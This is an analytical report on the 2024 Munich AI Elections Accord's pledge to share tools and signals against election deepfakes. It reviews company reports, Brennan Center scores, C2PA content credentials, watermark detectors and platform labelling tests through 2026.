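# The Munich Tech Accord's pledge to share tools and information against election deepfakes

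## What did the companies promise to share with each other?

Twenty technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The accord, whose full title is "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections", is a voluntary agreement to combat AI-made fakes that could mislead voters. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year, and fakes had already appeared in several campaigns. In January, robocalls with a cloned voice of President Joe Biden had urged voters in New Hampshire to skip the state's primary.

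Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok developed the agreement, according to a Washington Post story that Stars and Stripes (2024) ran three days before the signing. In *Meeting the moment* (2024), a Microsoft blog post for the launch, the company's president Brad Smith divided the signatories into firms whose AI services people can use to make deepfakes and firms whose consumer services people can use to spread them. OpenAI, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs belong to the first group, TikTok, Snap and X to the second, and Microsoft to both. Seven more companies joined later (Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr), bringing the total to 27 on the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*. The image generator Midjourney never appeared on the list.

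This split is why the promise to share mattered. A platform that hosts a fake usually did not make it, and the company whose tool made it usually cannot see where it went. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a similar point at the launch. He said AI content does not stay on one platform, so each company's defences depend on everybody else's, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public as *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

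The signatories made eight commitments: to develop technology for identifying AI content or certifying real content, to assess their models for risk, to try to detect deceptive fakes on their platforms, to deal appropriately with the ones they find, to build resilience across the industry by sharing tools and information, to be open with the public about their work, to keep consulting civil society and academics, and to support public awareness.

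The companies also kept the accord's scope fairly narrow. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines "deceptive AI election content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake how a candidate, election official or other key figure looks, sounds or acts, or that misinform people about when, where and how to vote. The definition excludes text and "cheapfakes", the signatories' word for traditional manipulation without AI, although they acknowledged that cheapfakes can do the same damage. The accord does not cover research models and demos, or models mainly for business customers. That last exclusion leaves a gap, since a voice clone from a business product can fool a voter as well as one from a consumer app. The commitments also apply only "where they are relevant" to a company's services, according to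 the Munich Security Conference's launch statement (2024), so a chip designer such as Arm had little to detect or take down.

### The wording of Commitment 5

The promise to share is the fifth commitment, a single sentence in which nearly every phrase limits what the companies owed.

The pledge begins with "sharing best practices", which is a plain commitment to act. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, later scored the companies in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). As its methodology explains, the center treated these words as binding and scrutinized them more than softer wording elsewhere in the accord, such as "this might include". But the signatories did not define a best practice or say with whom or how often they would share it, so one frank talk at an industry meeting would arguably have fulfilled the promise.

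The companies also committed to "exploring pathways to share" what the accord calls "best-in-class tools and/or technical signals". A technical signal here means data that lets another company recognise an item, such as a file fingerprint, a provenance mark or details of the account behind it. Because the pledge is only to explore, a company that looked into ways of passing data to a rival and dropped the idea after its lawyers objected would have kept its word. The "and/or" also allows a company to look into sharing tools and ignore signals entirely.

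The sentence ends with "in response to incidents". On the most natural reading, this phrase applies to the tools and signals, so the companies meant to help each other after something had happened, not to share data continuously. The phrase could also cover best practices, which would make the promise even weaker. Nobody defined an incident or said who declares one.

All eight commitments ran "through 2024". Germany held its federal election in February 2025, less than two months after that period ended. By then, Just Security, a law and policy journal, was writing about the end of the accord's time frame.

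Microsoft interpreted its own obligation more broadly. Smith wrote in a blog post that under the fifth commitment the company would share practices, tools and information about the deepfakes it detects with the rest of the sector and with suitable non-profit groups. This promise applied only to Microsoft, because the other companies signed the accord and not the blog post.

The larger omission is that the signatories created no channel for sharing, no database, no secretariat, no measure of success and no auditor. The Munich Security Conference did take on a coordinating role, but this falls short of a clearing house for fakes. Its page for *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* describes the conference as the convener, which supports the signatories and organises events.

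The industry already knew how to build a sharing system. Smith himself pointed to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist content. Its members put hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of files, into a common database, with labels for the type of content and the group behind it. Other members check their own platforms against the database and can record that they disagree with a label. GIFCT explains that written criteria limit what may go in, members share no user data, and each member decides for itself what to do about a match. In March 2023 the database held about 370,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's technology director (Thorley, 2023, *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*). Commitment 5 includes no such database or rules, though it did not prevent the companies from creating them.

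### What one company could hand to another

In a hypothetical case, somebody uses a commercial speech generator two days before an election to clone a candidate's voice and fake a confession to buying votes. The clip goes up on Platform A, and within hours users have copied it to Platforms B and C. Staff at A work out that it is fake. How B can respond depends on what A, or the maker of the generator, shares with it.

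If company A shares only its practices, company B learns how A checks a suspect recording, whom A calls at the candidate's office, and how A words a warning label. This helps, especially if B is small, but B still has to find and judge the clip on its own.

B could learn more from provenance data, meaning information about where a file came from and how someone made or edited it. Under the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the generator can attach a signed record, called Content Credentials, to the file. Any company with compatible software can then read the record without contacting the generator's maker. Because the record is attached to the file and not embedded in the sound, re-encoding the file or uploading it to a platform can strip or invalidate the record, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) note in *Watermarks and Fingerprints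 as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. If the copy on B was originally recorded by holding a phone up to a loudspeaker, it won't carry the record.

A watermark sits in the sound itself and so has a better chance of reaching B intact. But the generator must have added it before release, and a hidden watermark is useless to B without a detector, as the US standards agency NIST points out in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), separates watermarks by who can read them. Private ones can be read only by a limited group, such as a company's own staff. Restricted ones have a decoder that is licensed to selected partners, and public ones have a decoder that anyone can use. Makers have a decent reason to hesitate before making a decoder public, since an attacker with unlimited access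 to a detector can keep altering a file until the mark stops registering. Sharing the decoder only with other signatories would have been an obvious "pathway" for Commitment 5.

A detection classifier estimates from the content alone whether a file is AI-made. ElevenLabs had a public classifier for speech, which it listed among its measures in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). Anyone could upload a recording and learn whether it probably came from an ElevenLabs tool. But if our cloned candidate came from a competitor's generator, B would learn almost nothing from a negative result.

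For speed, a hash is probably the best thing A could send. B computes hashes of its own uploads and looks for matches, which works whether or not anybody marked the clip when they made it. A cryptographic hash matches only the identical file, so trimming half a second prevents a match. A perceptual hash gives similar values for similar content, so it can still match after modest changes, but it also produces some wrong matches. In 2023, Thorley called audio a gap in the counter-terrorism database. Methods for matching audio do exist, though, and when Kazempourradi and colleagues ran tests on altered copies, fingerprints recognised more of the audio than watermarks did.

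Wrong matches add up quickly on a large platform. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a service with millions of registered items can tolerate at most one false match per ten million comparisons. Say B receives ten million uploads a day and checks each against a list of a thousand known fakes. At that rate, its ten billion daily comparisons would wrongly flag about a thousand uploads. Someone has to review these, as Young and colleagues recommend. Even a correct match shows only that B has the same clip as A. A has judged the clip to be fake, and B can accept that judgement or check it.

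Finally, the maker of the generator could share details of the account that produced the clip. ElevenLabs reported that it can trace a clip to the account that made it. With a username or an email address, B could look for the same person's other uploads. Companies already share such details to fight child abuse through a programme called Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern* stresses that these signals are clues for an investigation, not proof. They are also personal data, so they are much harder to share than a hash.

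### Four tests

"Sharing" can therefore mean anything from a conference talk to an email address sent at midnight. Four tests, each more demanding than the one before, keep these apart:

1. The companies exchanged practices.
2. They explored a route for sharing tools or signals.
3. One signatory made available a tool that another signatory can use.
4. One signatory passed a signal to another in a named incident.

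Commitment 5 required only the first two, so a company that never shared a hash broke no promise. The first two are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because companies can share practices and plans in private meetings that leave no public trace. The third is easier to check, at least where the tool is public and anyone can try it. The fourth would be the best evidence that the cooperation worked when it was needed, but outsiders would normally learn of it only if one of the companies disclosed it.

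### Reactions at the signing

The Brussels think tank Bruegel defended the accord's looseness in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), published four days after the launch. It called the complaints about enforcement and vagueness valid "but also beside the point". Nobody had a complete solution to election fakes, it argued, and even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's votes. But the accord did commit competitors to cooperate. Bruegel expected little new technology from firms that had not already invested in the problem, but thought even they should be able to share best practice.

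O'Brien and Swenson (2024) plausibly suggest in their Associated Press report, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, that the accord's vagueness likely helped win over such a varied group of companies. X was not in the draft that the Post saw, and its joining was one of the day's surprises. Clegg told the Associated Press that each company rightly had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant to put everyone in a "straitjacket".

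Critics had heard such promises before. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) came out on the day of the launch. The media advocacy group had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped in the year to November 2023, while the companies laid off more than 40,000 people, and it doubted that new tools could make up for missing moderators. The consumer group behind Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* welcomed the pledge and called self-policing insufficient. The Brennan Center gave the most specific criticism. It called the commitments "entirely unenforceable", noted that about half of the companies had made similar promises to the White House the summer before, and objected that the accord contained neither a duty to report progress nor benchmarks by which others could track it. (A year later it rated the companies anyway, from their own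 accounts, in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).)

Bruegel's defence justifies some of these gaps better than others. Uncertainty about what detection tools could do is a fair reason not to promise that they would work, but it doesn't justify leaving out reporting, since a company can count the signals it sent to others without solving any technical problem. Clegg's straitjacket argument is also weak, because the counter-terrorism database lets members share hashes while each keeps its own rules. The critics also paid little attention to this part of the accord. The Brennan Center asked each company for monthly reports on eight subjects, from staffing and removals to work with civil society, but not on what the companies had shared with each other.

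## What did they report sharing during the 2024 elections?

Three months after the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the companies what they were sharing with each other. His questions led to the first of three rounds of reporting on the accord. The signatories published a progress update in September 2024, and the Brennan Center sent its own requests in December. Most of the public evidence on Commitment 5 comes from these three rounds, in all of which the companies described their own work.

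### Senator Warner's letters

Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies on 14 May 2024 and gave them ten days to answer nine questions (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2024). In the ninth, he asked about the current state of information sharing between platforms on detecting AI-made or manipulated content that could serve malicious ends, such as election disinformation. He also asked, "Will your company commit to participation in a common database of violative content?"

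The second part of Warner's question went well beyond the accord, because nobody had promised a database in Munich. But the question was too narrow in another way, because Warner put it only to companies that run social media or other services for distributing content, not to the makers of AI generators. ElevenLabs can trace a clip to the account that made it, but it did not have to say whether it would tell a platform.

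Twenty companies replied to Senator Mark Warner, but Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content ahead of 2024* (2024) counted 19 replies. Meta, TikTok and X all avoided giving a yes or no answer about the database.

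Meta (2024) wrote that it was working with other companies in the industry on technology to help platforms recognise AI-made uploads. It was also developing common standards through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. It gave one example of joint action against malicious accounts and did not mention the database.

TikTok (2024) also cited the Partnership on AI, along with a working exchange of hashes through StopNCII.org. People can report intimate images of themselves to StopNCII.org, which turns the images into hashes and passes these to TikTok and other companies so that they can remove copies. On a common database, TikTok said only that it "welcomes the opportunity to join additional initiatives". Earlier in the same letter, TikTok wrote that it searches continuously for reposts of AI content it has already removed.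 It also wrote that it would look to fact-checkers, civil society and other experts for alerts about AI content spreading elsewhere online, but it did not mention alerts from other platforms.

Wifredo Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, ignored the numbered questions and wrote mainly about Community Notes, the system through which X's users add context to misleading posts. When a user writes a note about an image, X also shows it on other posts with the same image. About 3,500 such notes were appearing on more than 331,000 posts. X could therefore already recognise copies of a known image on its own site, as a shared database would do across several sites. Fernández did not offer to share those matches with anyone else, though X publishes its notes daily and a rival could in principle read them. He promised to "continue to explore ways to collaborate with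 fellow signatories" on sharing practices and information, which nearly repeats the wording of Commitment 5 and adds no detail.

The Brennan Center's review later summarised the letters, including those from Google, Snap and Microsoft, in a scoring table. Google listed its memberships in industry bodies and reported helping other companies develop systems for managing threats. Snap cited "information sharing agreements with other companies", which sounds closer to a standing channel than anything in the other five replies, but the table doesn't name the partners or subject of these agreements. Snap also cited its membership of the Tech Coalition, the child-safety group behind Lantern, so the agreements may have had nothing to do with elections. Snap told Warner that it did not try to detect AI-generated content as such, so it is unclear what it could have shared about deepfakes in particular.

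Microsoft told Warner that it was "actively participating in a multi-stakeholder approach". According to the Brennan Center's summary, Microsoft's examples included hash-sharing initiatives against child sexual abuse material and terrorism. Microsoft and TikTok were therefore both citing working exchanges of fingerprints for other kinds of content. None of the three platforms whose letters avoided the database question gave a reason for not extending these exchanges to elections. The companies may have had a fair one, since people disagree far more about whether a faked candidate is deception or satire than they do about child abuse.

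Trend Micro, a security company with no social network, gave the clearest answer on sharing. According to the Brennan Center, it was "potentially open" to joining information-sharing programmes on malicious AI content, meaning it was not yet in one.

On 7 August, 90 days before the US election, Warner wrote that he saw "promising avenues for collaboration, information-sharing, and standards development" in the companies' replies. He was also "deeply concerned by the lack of robust and standardized information-sharing mechanisms", and called for the companies to catalogue harmful AI content systematically. His assessment seems fair, since the replies describe plenty of cooperation on standards and almost none on particular fakes. Warner (2026) was still asking companies to "initiate" information-sharing mechanisms before the next midterms.

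### The September 2024 update

Fourteen of the 27 signatories contributed to the AI Elections Accord's progress update, which covers February to September 2024. The Brennan Center wrote in its brief that less than half contributed, but its own table also lists 14 entries. Amazon, Snap and X were among those that did not contribute. The Brennan Center found material relevant to Commitment 5 in only seven of the entries.

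The companies mostly reported memberships in joint organizations. OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May and Meta joined in September. Google reported that it had joined too. Adobe wrote that the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group it co-founded to promote Content Credentials, had grown to more than 3,300 members. Google also listed memberships in the Partnership on AI, the engineering consortium ML Commons, and the Frontier Model Forum, in which AI developers share safety practices.

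Companies can exchange best practices in such bodies, so these memberships are relevant to the first half of Commitment 5. They are weaker evidence that the accord changed anything. Adobe, for example, co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, five years before Munich. A seat on a standards committee also doesn't oblige a company to alert anyone when a fake appears.

The bilateral projects were more concrete, and Microsoft had the most of them. Microsoft and Truepic, a company that authenticates photos and videos, built an app for campaigns and newsrooms to record media with Content Credentials attached. Microsoft also worked with TrueMedia to offer governments, civil society groups and journalists free tools for checking suspect media, and with OpenAI to set up a $2 million fund for AI education. ElevenLabs used its own models and methods to help Reality Defender improve its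 deepfake detectors. OpenAI gave research labs and journalism non-profits a classifier for images from its DALL·E 3 generator.

Most of this help went to people outside the accord. Reality Defender never signed it, and OpenAI did not report giving its classifier to any platform that signed. However, Meta released a watermarking method as open source and ElevenLabs' speech classifier was public, so rivals could use either. Truepic's camera software also went into a Microsoft product, but it verifies real footage rather than detecting fakes.

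The most useful sharing in the update is easy to miss because the companies mostly described it as labelling. LinkedIn and TikTok reported reading Content Credentials in uploaded files. Meta had begun in May to label images from other companies' generators when it detected what it called "industry-shared signals". All three platforms were relying on marks attached by someone else's software, a form of cooperation that works at scale without the companies having to contact each other. But these marks show only how a file was made. A campaign's harmless AI illustration can carry the same mark as a faked confession, so the platform still has to tell them apart.

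The companies wrote least about sharing threat intelligence, which is information about who is behind an operation and how they work. OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted several covert influence operations and shared intelligence with "government, civil society, and industry stakeholders". It did not name the recipients or say whether any of the operations involved a deepfake. Meta pointed to its public reports on malicious actors, which any company can read, but only after Meta has finished its investigation. Anthropic promised to work more closely with industry before the US election but did not say how.

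None of the 14 entries describes a standing channel for signatories to alert each other to specific election deepfakes. Microsoft came closest, with a portal where candidates, campaigns and election authorities could report suspected deepfakes of themselves. Those reports went to Microsoft, which did not mention any way of passing them on to other platforms. Its entry also did not report on Brad Smith's February promise to tell the rest of the sector about deepfakes the company detected.

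### The Brennan Center's scores

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for anything they had not already reported, and 12 responded. It published its review on 13 February 2025. For each round of reporting, it gave every company one of three ratings on each commitment: met, partially met, or "failure to report/no progress". It used the company's best rating across the rounds as its composite score. The Brennan Center could also mark a commitment "not applicable" if it made no sense for a company's products. It acknowledged that it did not check whether the companies' claims were true.

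For Commitment 5, a count of the composite scores in the table comes out exactly even. Nine companies met the commitment, nine partially met it, and nine either failed or reported nothing. The nine that met it got there by quite different routes:

| Company | Reply to Warner | September update | December request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Met | Met | No reply |
| ElevenLabs | Met | Met | Met |
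| Google | Met | Met | Met |
| IBM | Met | No entry | No reply |
| Meta | Partially met | Met | No reply |
| Microsoft | Met | Met | Partially met |
| OpenAI | Met | Partially met | Met |
| TikTok | Met | Sharing not addressed | Sharing not addressed |
| Truepic | Met | Met | No reply |

Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, Inflection, Intuit, LG AI Research, Snap, Stability AI and TrueMedia partially met the commitment. The last nine were Gen, GitHub, LinkedIn, McAfee, NetApp, Nota, Trend Micro, X and Zefr.

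Only ElevenLabs and Google earned the top rating in every round. The Brennan Center rated TikTok's letter to Warner "met" because it mentioned the Partnership on AI, the Content Authenticity Initiative and the StopNCII hashes. The Center found nothing about Commitment 5 in TikTok's September entry or December reply, and rated both "not met". TikTok's composite rating is still "met" because the composite uses the best of the three ratings.

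The rule is reasonable, since a company that fully described its work in May shouldn't lose marks for not repeating it in December. But the only example in TikTok's May report of passing signals between companies concerned intimate images. The score is therefore evidence that TikTok cooperated with others on harmful media in general, but not that it exchanged anything about an election fake.

IBM's score is harder to defend. Its "met" rating was based on open-source AI toolkits and membership of two general alliances, the Data and Trust Alliance and the AI Alliance. The Brennan Center's summary connects none of these to deceptive election content. Amazon listed similar memberships, including the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI, but was rated "partially met" because it described no action beyond membership. Google's September entry had much the same list, plus C2PA, and was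 rated "met".

Adobe and Arm also got different scores for their C2PA membership, but here the difference makes more sense. Both told Warner that they were founders of the coalition. Adobe also reported work in its technical groups and a free software kit that lets others add Content Credentials to their products, while Arm gave little detail about what it had done. The Brennan Center was rating how well each company documented its part, which is sensible but favours companies that write better letters.

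The wording of the test also made "met" easier to earn. The Brennan Center paraphrases Commitment 5 at the top of its table as sharing best practices and exploring pathways to sharing tools, which omits the accord's phrases "technical signals" and "in response to incidents". A company could therefore be rated "met" without having sent, received or discussed a signal about a fake.

At the other end of the scale, companies that reported nothing get the same "not met" rating as companies that failed to share. NetApp and Zefr reported nothing in any round, so outsiders can't tell what they did. LinkedIn got "not met" for sharing, while its parent company, Microsoft, got "met". LinkedIn had reported reading other companies' Content Credentials, but the Brennan Center credited that under a different commitment. X also got "not met", although Fernández had promised to keep exploring ways to share,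 and the accord asked companies only to explore sharing tools and signals. The rating still seems right, because X did not report having done so.

The Brennan Center may have given some companies too much credit by taking their word, and others too little because they shared tools or information privately and never wrote it down. The nine "met" ratings are best read as a count of companies that could describe some cooperation with others on AI or harmful content.

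### Did one signatory ever warn another?

The best candidate for an example of sharing is in Meta's letter to Warner of 11 June. Meta wrote that it had disrupted several networks that used content from other companies' AI systems, and that it had been able "to work with a third-party GenAI platform" to stop the networks from using both companies' services. The accord's split between generators and platforms called for this kind of cooperation, in which each company acts against the same operation on its own services.

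Meta did not name the other company, which may not have signed the accord. It was plausibly OpenAI, which had mentioned sharing intelligence with industry in September, but neither company named the other in these reports. Meta also didn't say who contacted whom, or what content the networks had made. If the networks were posting AI-written text, the case falls outside the accord.

Oddly, the Brennan Center's summary of the letter leaves out this episode. The Center rated Meta's reply only "partially met" on Commitment 5 because it gave no details about specific actions. Meta's "met" rating came from its September entry, for open-source watermarking, its involvement with the Partnership on AI and its new seat at C2PA.

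Neither the September update nor the Brennan Center's summaries of the letters and emails contains a named case in which one signatory alerted another to a particular election deepfake. The weeks just before the US vote, when such alerts would have mattered most, are the worst documented, because the update stops in September and fewer than half of the companies answered in December. Security teams at rival companies may well have called each other without telling their policy departments. But the companies filled their reports with video series, training sessions and voter guides, so they would probably have included a deepfake caught through a competitor's warning, which would have made a better story.

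## Can one company's tools recognise fakes made with another's?

Sometimes they can, mostly when the generator's maker has marked the file and the platform reads that kind of mark. A reporter for Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested this for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). The best platforms labelled two thirds of the AI files he posted, while Instagram labelled one image in seven.

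### How a credential travels

Suppose somebody makes a picture of a candidate with ChatGPT and posts it on LinkedIn. Under the process in C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), four things should happen:

1. The generator writes a record stating that the file is new, that AI made it, and which tool produced it and when.
2. The generator signs the record cryptographically and embeds it in the file. The record includes a hash of the picture, so a later change to the picture breaks the match.
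3. LinkedIn's software extracts the record and checks the signature. C2PA calls a record "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or the picture, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers.
4. LinkedIn shows a small "Cr" icon on the post, which opens the file's history.

IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news media, points out that a program reading credentials only extracts the information the creator or publisher attached and checks that it is intact. The program doesn't examine the picture itself for signs of AI. A picture without a record might therefore be a real photograph, the output of a tool that doesn't sign its images, or a ChatGPT image that has lost its record.

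Re-encoding a file, uploading it or taking a screenshot of it can remove the record. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design", because many ordinary tools strip metadata for legitimate reasons and forcing them to keep it could harm compatibility and users' control. C2PA's remedy is a watermark or fingerprint that software can use to look up the lost record in a registry.

The last step can fail even when the first three work. Andy Parsons, who runs content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users.

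A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these losses multiply. Suppose 80% of AI fakes come from tools that sign their output, 70% of those still carry the record when they reach a platform, the platform can read 80% of those records, and it puts a visible label on 80% of the files it has read. The share of fakes that end up with a label is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 36%. Even if the platform labelled every file it read, that share would rise only to 45%. And somebody who wants to fool voters can post a screenshot of the fake, which won't carry the record.

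### Who uses the standard

Most of the large signatories joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. Google joined on 8 February, eight days before the accord, according to C2PA's announcement. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon followed between May and September. OpenAI also began signing images from DALL·E 3 that year. In the AI Elections Accord's update, TikTok said that in May it became the first video or social media platform to start implementing credentials.

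TikTok joined the committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). By then, eight of the committee's eleven members had signed the accord. The other three were the BBC, Sony and the advertising group Publicis.

However, membership is a poor guide to what a company's products do. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed credentials in AI content, according to IPTC. Meta has been on the committee since 2024, yet Indicator found in March 2026 that it did not seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from its own generator. Meta instead used a simpler tag in the file's ordinary metadata.

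Even companies that sign their content may not do it in a way that others can read. C2PA opened a programme in June 2025 to test whether products implement the standard correctly. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. A company whose product hasn't passed can declare that it meets the standard, but C2PA warns that the product's output may not work with other companies' software.

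X is the most prominent holdout. Twitter belonged to C2PA until Elon Musk bought it, and Grok, the AI model that X offers its users, did not support the standard in early 2026. That March, X introduced a "Made with AI" label that users apply to their own posts (Ngugi, 2026, *X Rolls Out “Made with AI” Label for Content Creators*). X also seems to apply it automatically at times. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) describes a test with images from three generators, in which X labelled the one from ChatGPT but not those from Gemini or Grok. The test was tiny, and other users reported that X had labelled their Gemini images. X has not explained how it decides which images to label.

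Phone and camera makers have adopted digital signatures faster than some platforms have. Google's Pixel phones and certain models from Sony, Canon, Nikon and Leica can digitally sign a picture as the user takes it. This helps a campaign prove that its own footage is real but does little to expose a fake.

### What happened to test uploads

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest test. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file carried credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed users any notice, which was in a description they had to click to open and labelled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

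One clip isn't enough to establish a success rate, but it matters that every platform stripped the record. Even if a platform reads the record before deleting it, a voter or journalist who downloads the clip can no longer check it, and neither can another platform where someone reposts that copy.

Indicator ran a much larger test that month, with 516 posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

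In the March 2026 test, Indicator used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Much of the remaining failure came from companies using different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* works out from the results which platform could read what:

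| Generator | Mark in the file | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, simpler version | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently not read |
| Google | Content Credentials, more complex version | Labelled | Not labelled | Apparently not read |
| Meta | Tag in ordinary metadata | Not labelled | Labelled | Some labelled |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the files from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. Pinterest never signed the accord, but no platform that signed it scored higher.

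This failure is embarrassing because it has little to do with the hard problem of spotting fakes. Three signatories were marking their files in three ways, and not all the platforms could read them. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt the standard and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC isn't neutral, since it defined the tag that Meta uses, but its proposed fix looks easy to implement.

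The tests probably overstate how well the platforms recognise fakes. Indicator's March files came from large companies that mark their output, but someone trying to deceive voters can remove the mark before posting or choose a generator that doesn't add one.

Some of the results may also be out of date. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that YouTube made its labels more prominent during 2026 and began to label some undisclosed realistic AI content automatically. TikTok says it has labelled more than three billion items, but that count includes labels creators added themselves, and TikTok gave no total to compare it with.

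In a case about a post that Meta had left up without a "High Risk AI" label, Meta's own review body, the Oversight Board (2026), told the company to meet its public commitments. The Board also told Meta to use its own tools and others available in the industry against deceptive AI content that spreads between platforms.

### Shared detectors

When a file has lost its credentials, a company needs another way to recognise it. The signatories' joint projects in 2024 produced no method that worked across companies.

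Microsoft's project with the non-profit TrueMedia to offer free detection tools did not last long, because TrueMedia closed in January 2025 and released its technology as open source. Truepic, which worked with Microsoft on an app for recording real footage, also equipped the Carter Center's observers to record digitally signed photos and videos at Venezuela's 2024 election.

ElevenLabs worked with two detection companies, Reality Defender and Loccus, according to the Brennan Center's table. Those who gained access were Reality Defender's clients, including governments and international businesses. ElevenLabs gave no figure for how much its help improved the detectors.

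OpenAI published accuracy figures for the image classifier it gave to outside researchers. In its own tests in 2024, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images but flagged only 5 to 10% of images from other companies' models. Like ElevenLabs' speech classifier, it was of little use on competitors' output. Amazon's watermark checker worked only on images from Amazon's Titan generator. Adobe told Senator Warner that it did not yet consider detection tools accurate enough and preferred to work on provenance.

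Companies began to open their watermark detectors more widely in late 2025. In October, the Post reported that only OpenAI could use its detector for Sora's hidden marks and that the public could not use Google's detector for its SynthID watermark. A month later, Google let anyone check an image for SynthID in its Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Google then extended the checks to Search and Chrome (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

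The most substantial sharing came in May 2026, when OpenAI started putting Google's SynthID watermark in its own images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also announced a public tool that checks for both the watermark and Content Credentials. In July, OpenAI added support for audio and let other organisations build the check into their own systems. ElevenLabs and the chipmaker Nvidia are adopting SynthID too, according to daily.dev's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, a summary of Google's announcement. Two direct competitors using the same watermark is closer cooperation than anything the signatories reported in 2024.

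Companies that share a watermark still have no single place to check for it. OpenAI's tool covers only OpenAI's content. The EBU, the association of public broadcasters, surveyed the detectors available in summer 2026 and found that Google's worked only on content from Google's tools (EBU, 2026). Google has announced a paid service for businesses that is meant to cover other companies' models. Meta uses its own watermark, and TikTok's detector covers only tools from its parent company, ByteDance. Nvidia offers broadcasters and content moderators a detector that needs no watermark and is meant to work on any AI video, but the EBU got mixed results from the demo.

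The detectors are useful when a faker happens to use a generator they cover. In July 2026, Snopes fact-checkers exposed a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed by finding a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). By then, many people had shared it.

Companies' detectors are also less reliable than the announcements suggest. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies and ran 243 tests, described in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. They found detectors from only six of the companies, and just one of the six recognised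 every image from its own company's generator, which should be easier than recognising images from another company's.

### The accord or the law?

The standard predates the accord. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies began developing Content Credentials in 2021. Google, OpenAI and other AI companies had also already promised the Biden administration that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated.

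The strongest evidence that the accord had influence comes from May to September 2024, when three signatories joined C2PA's committee and TikTok and LinkedIn began reading credentials. Having made a public promise with an election approaching may well have led companies to take some of these steps sooner. But the steps continued work already under way, and companies outside the accord, such as Pinterest, made similar moves later.

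The law better explains the detectors of 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires makers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable, and organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes. Indicator reports that all providers offering their products in the EU had until 2 December to make their content detectable. Since 2 August, California has also required makers of AI generators with at least a million monthly users to offer a public detector.

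The timing is consistent with companies responding to the law. Meta and TikTok released their public detectors that summer, and some companies committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. OpenAI said in October that it was extending its marks to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. The law is probably not the only reason, since Google opened its detector nine months before the deadline and Meta named AI transparency as a priority for the US midterms. Compliance is also incomplete, since seven companies have no detector.

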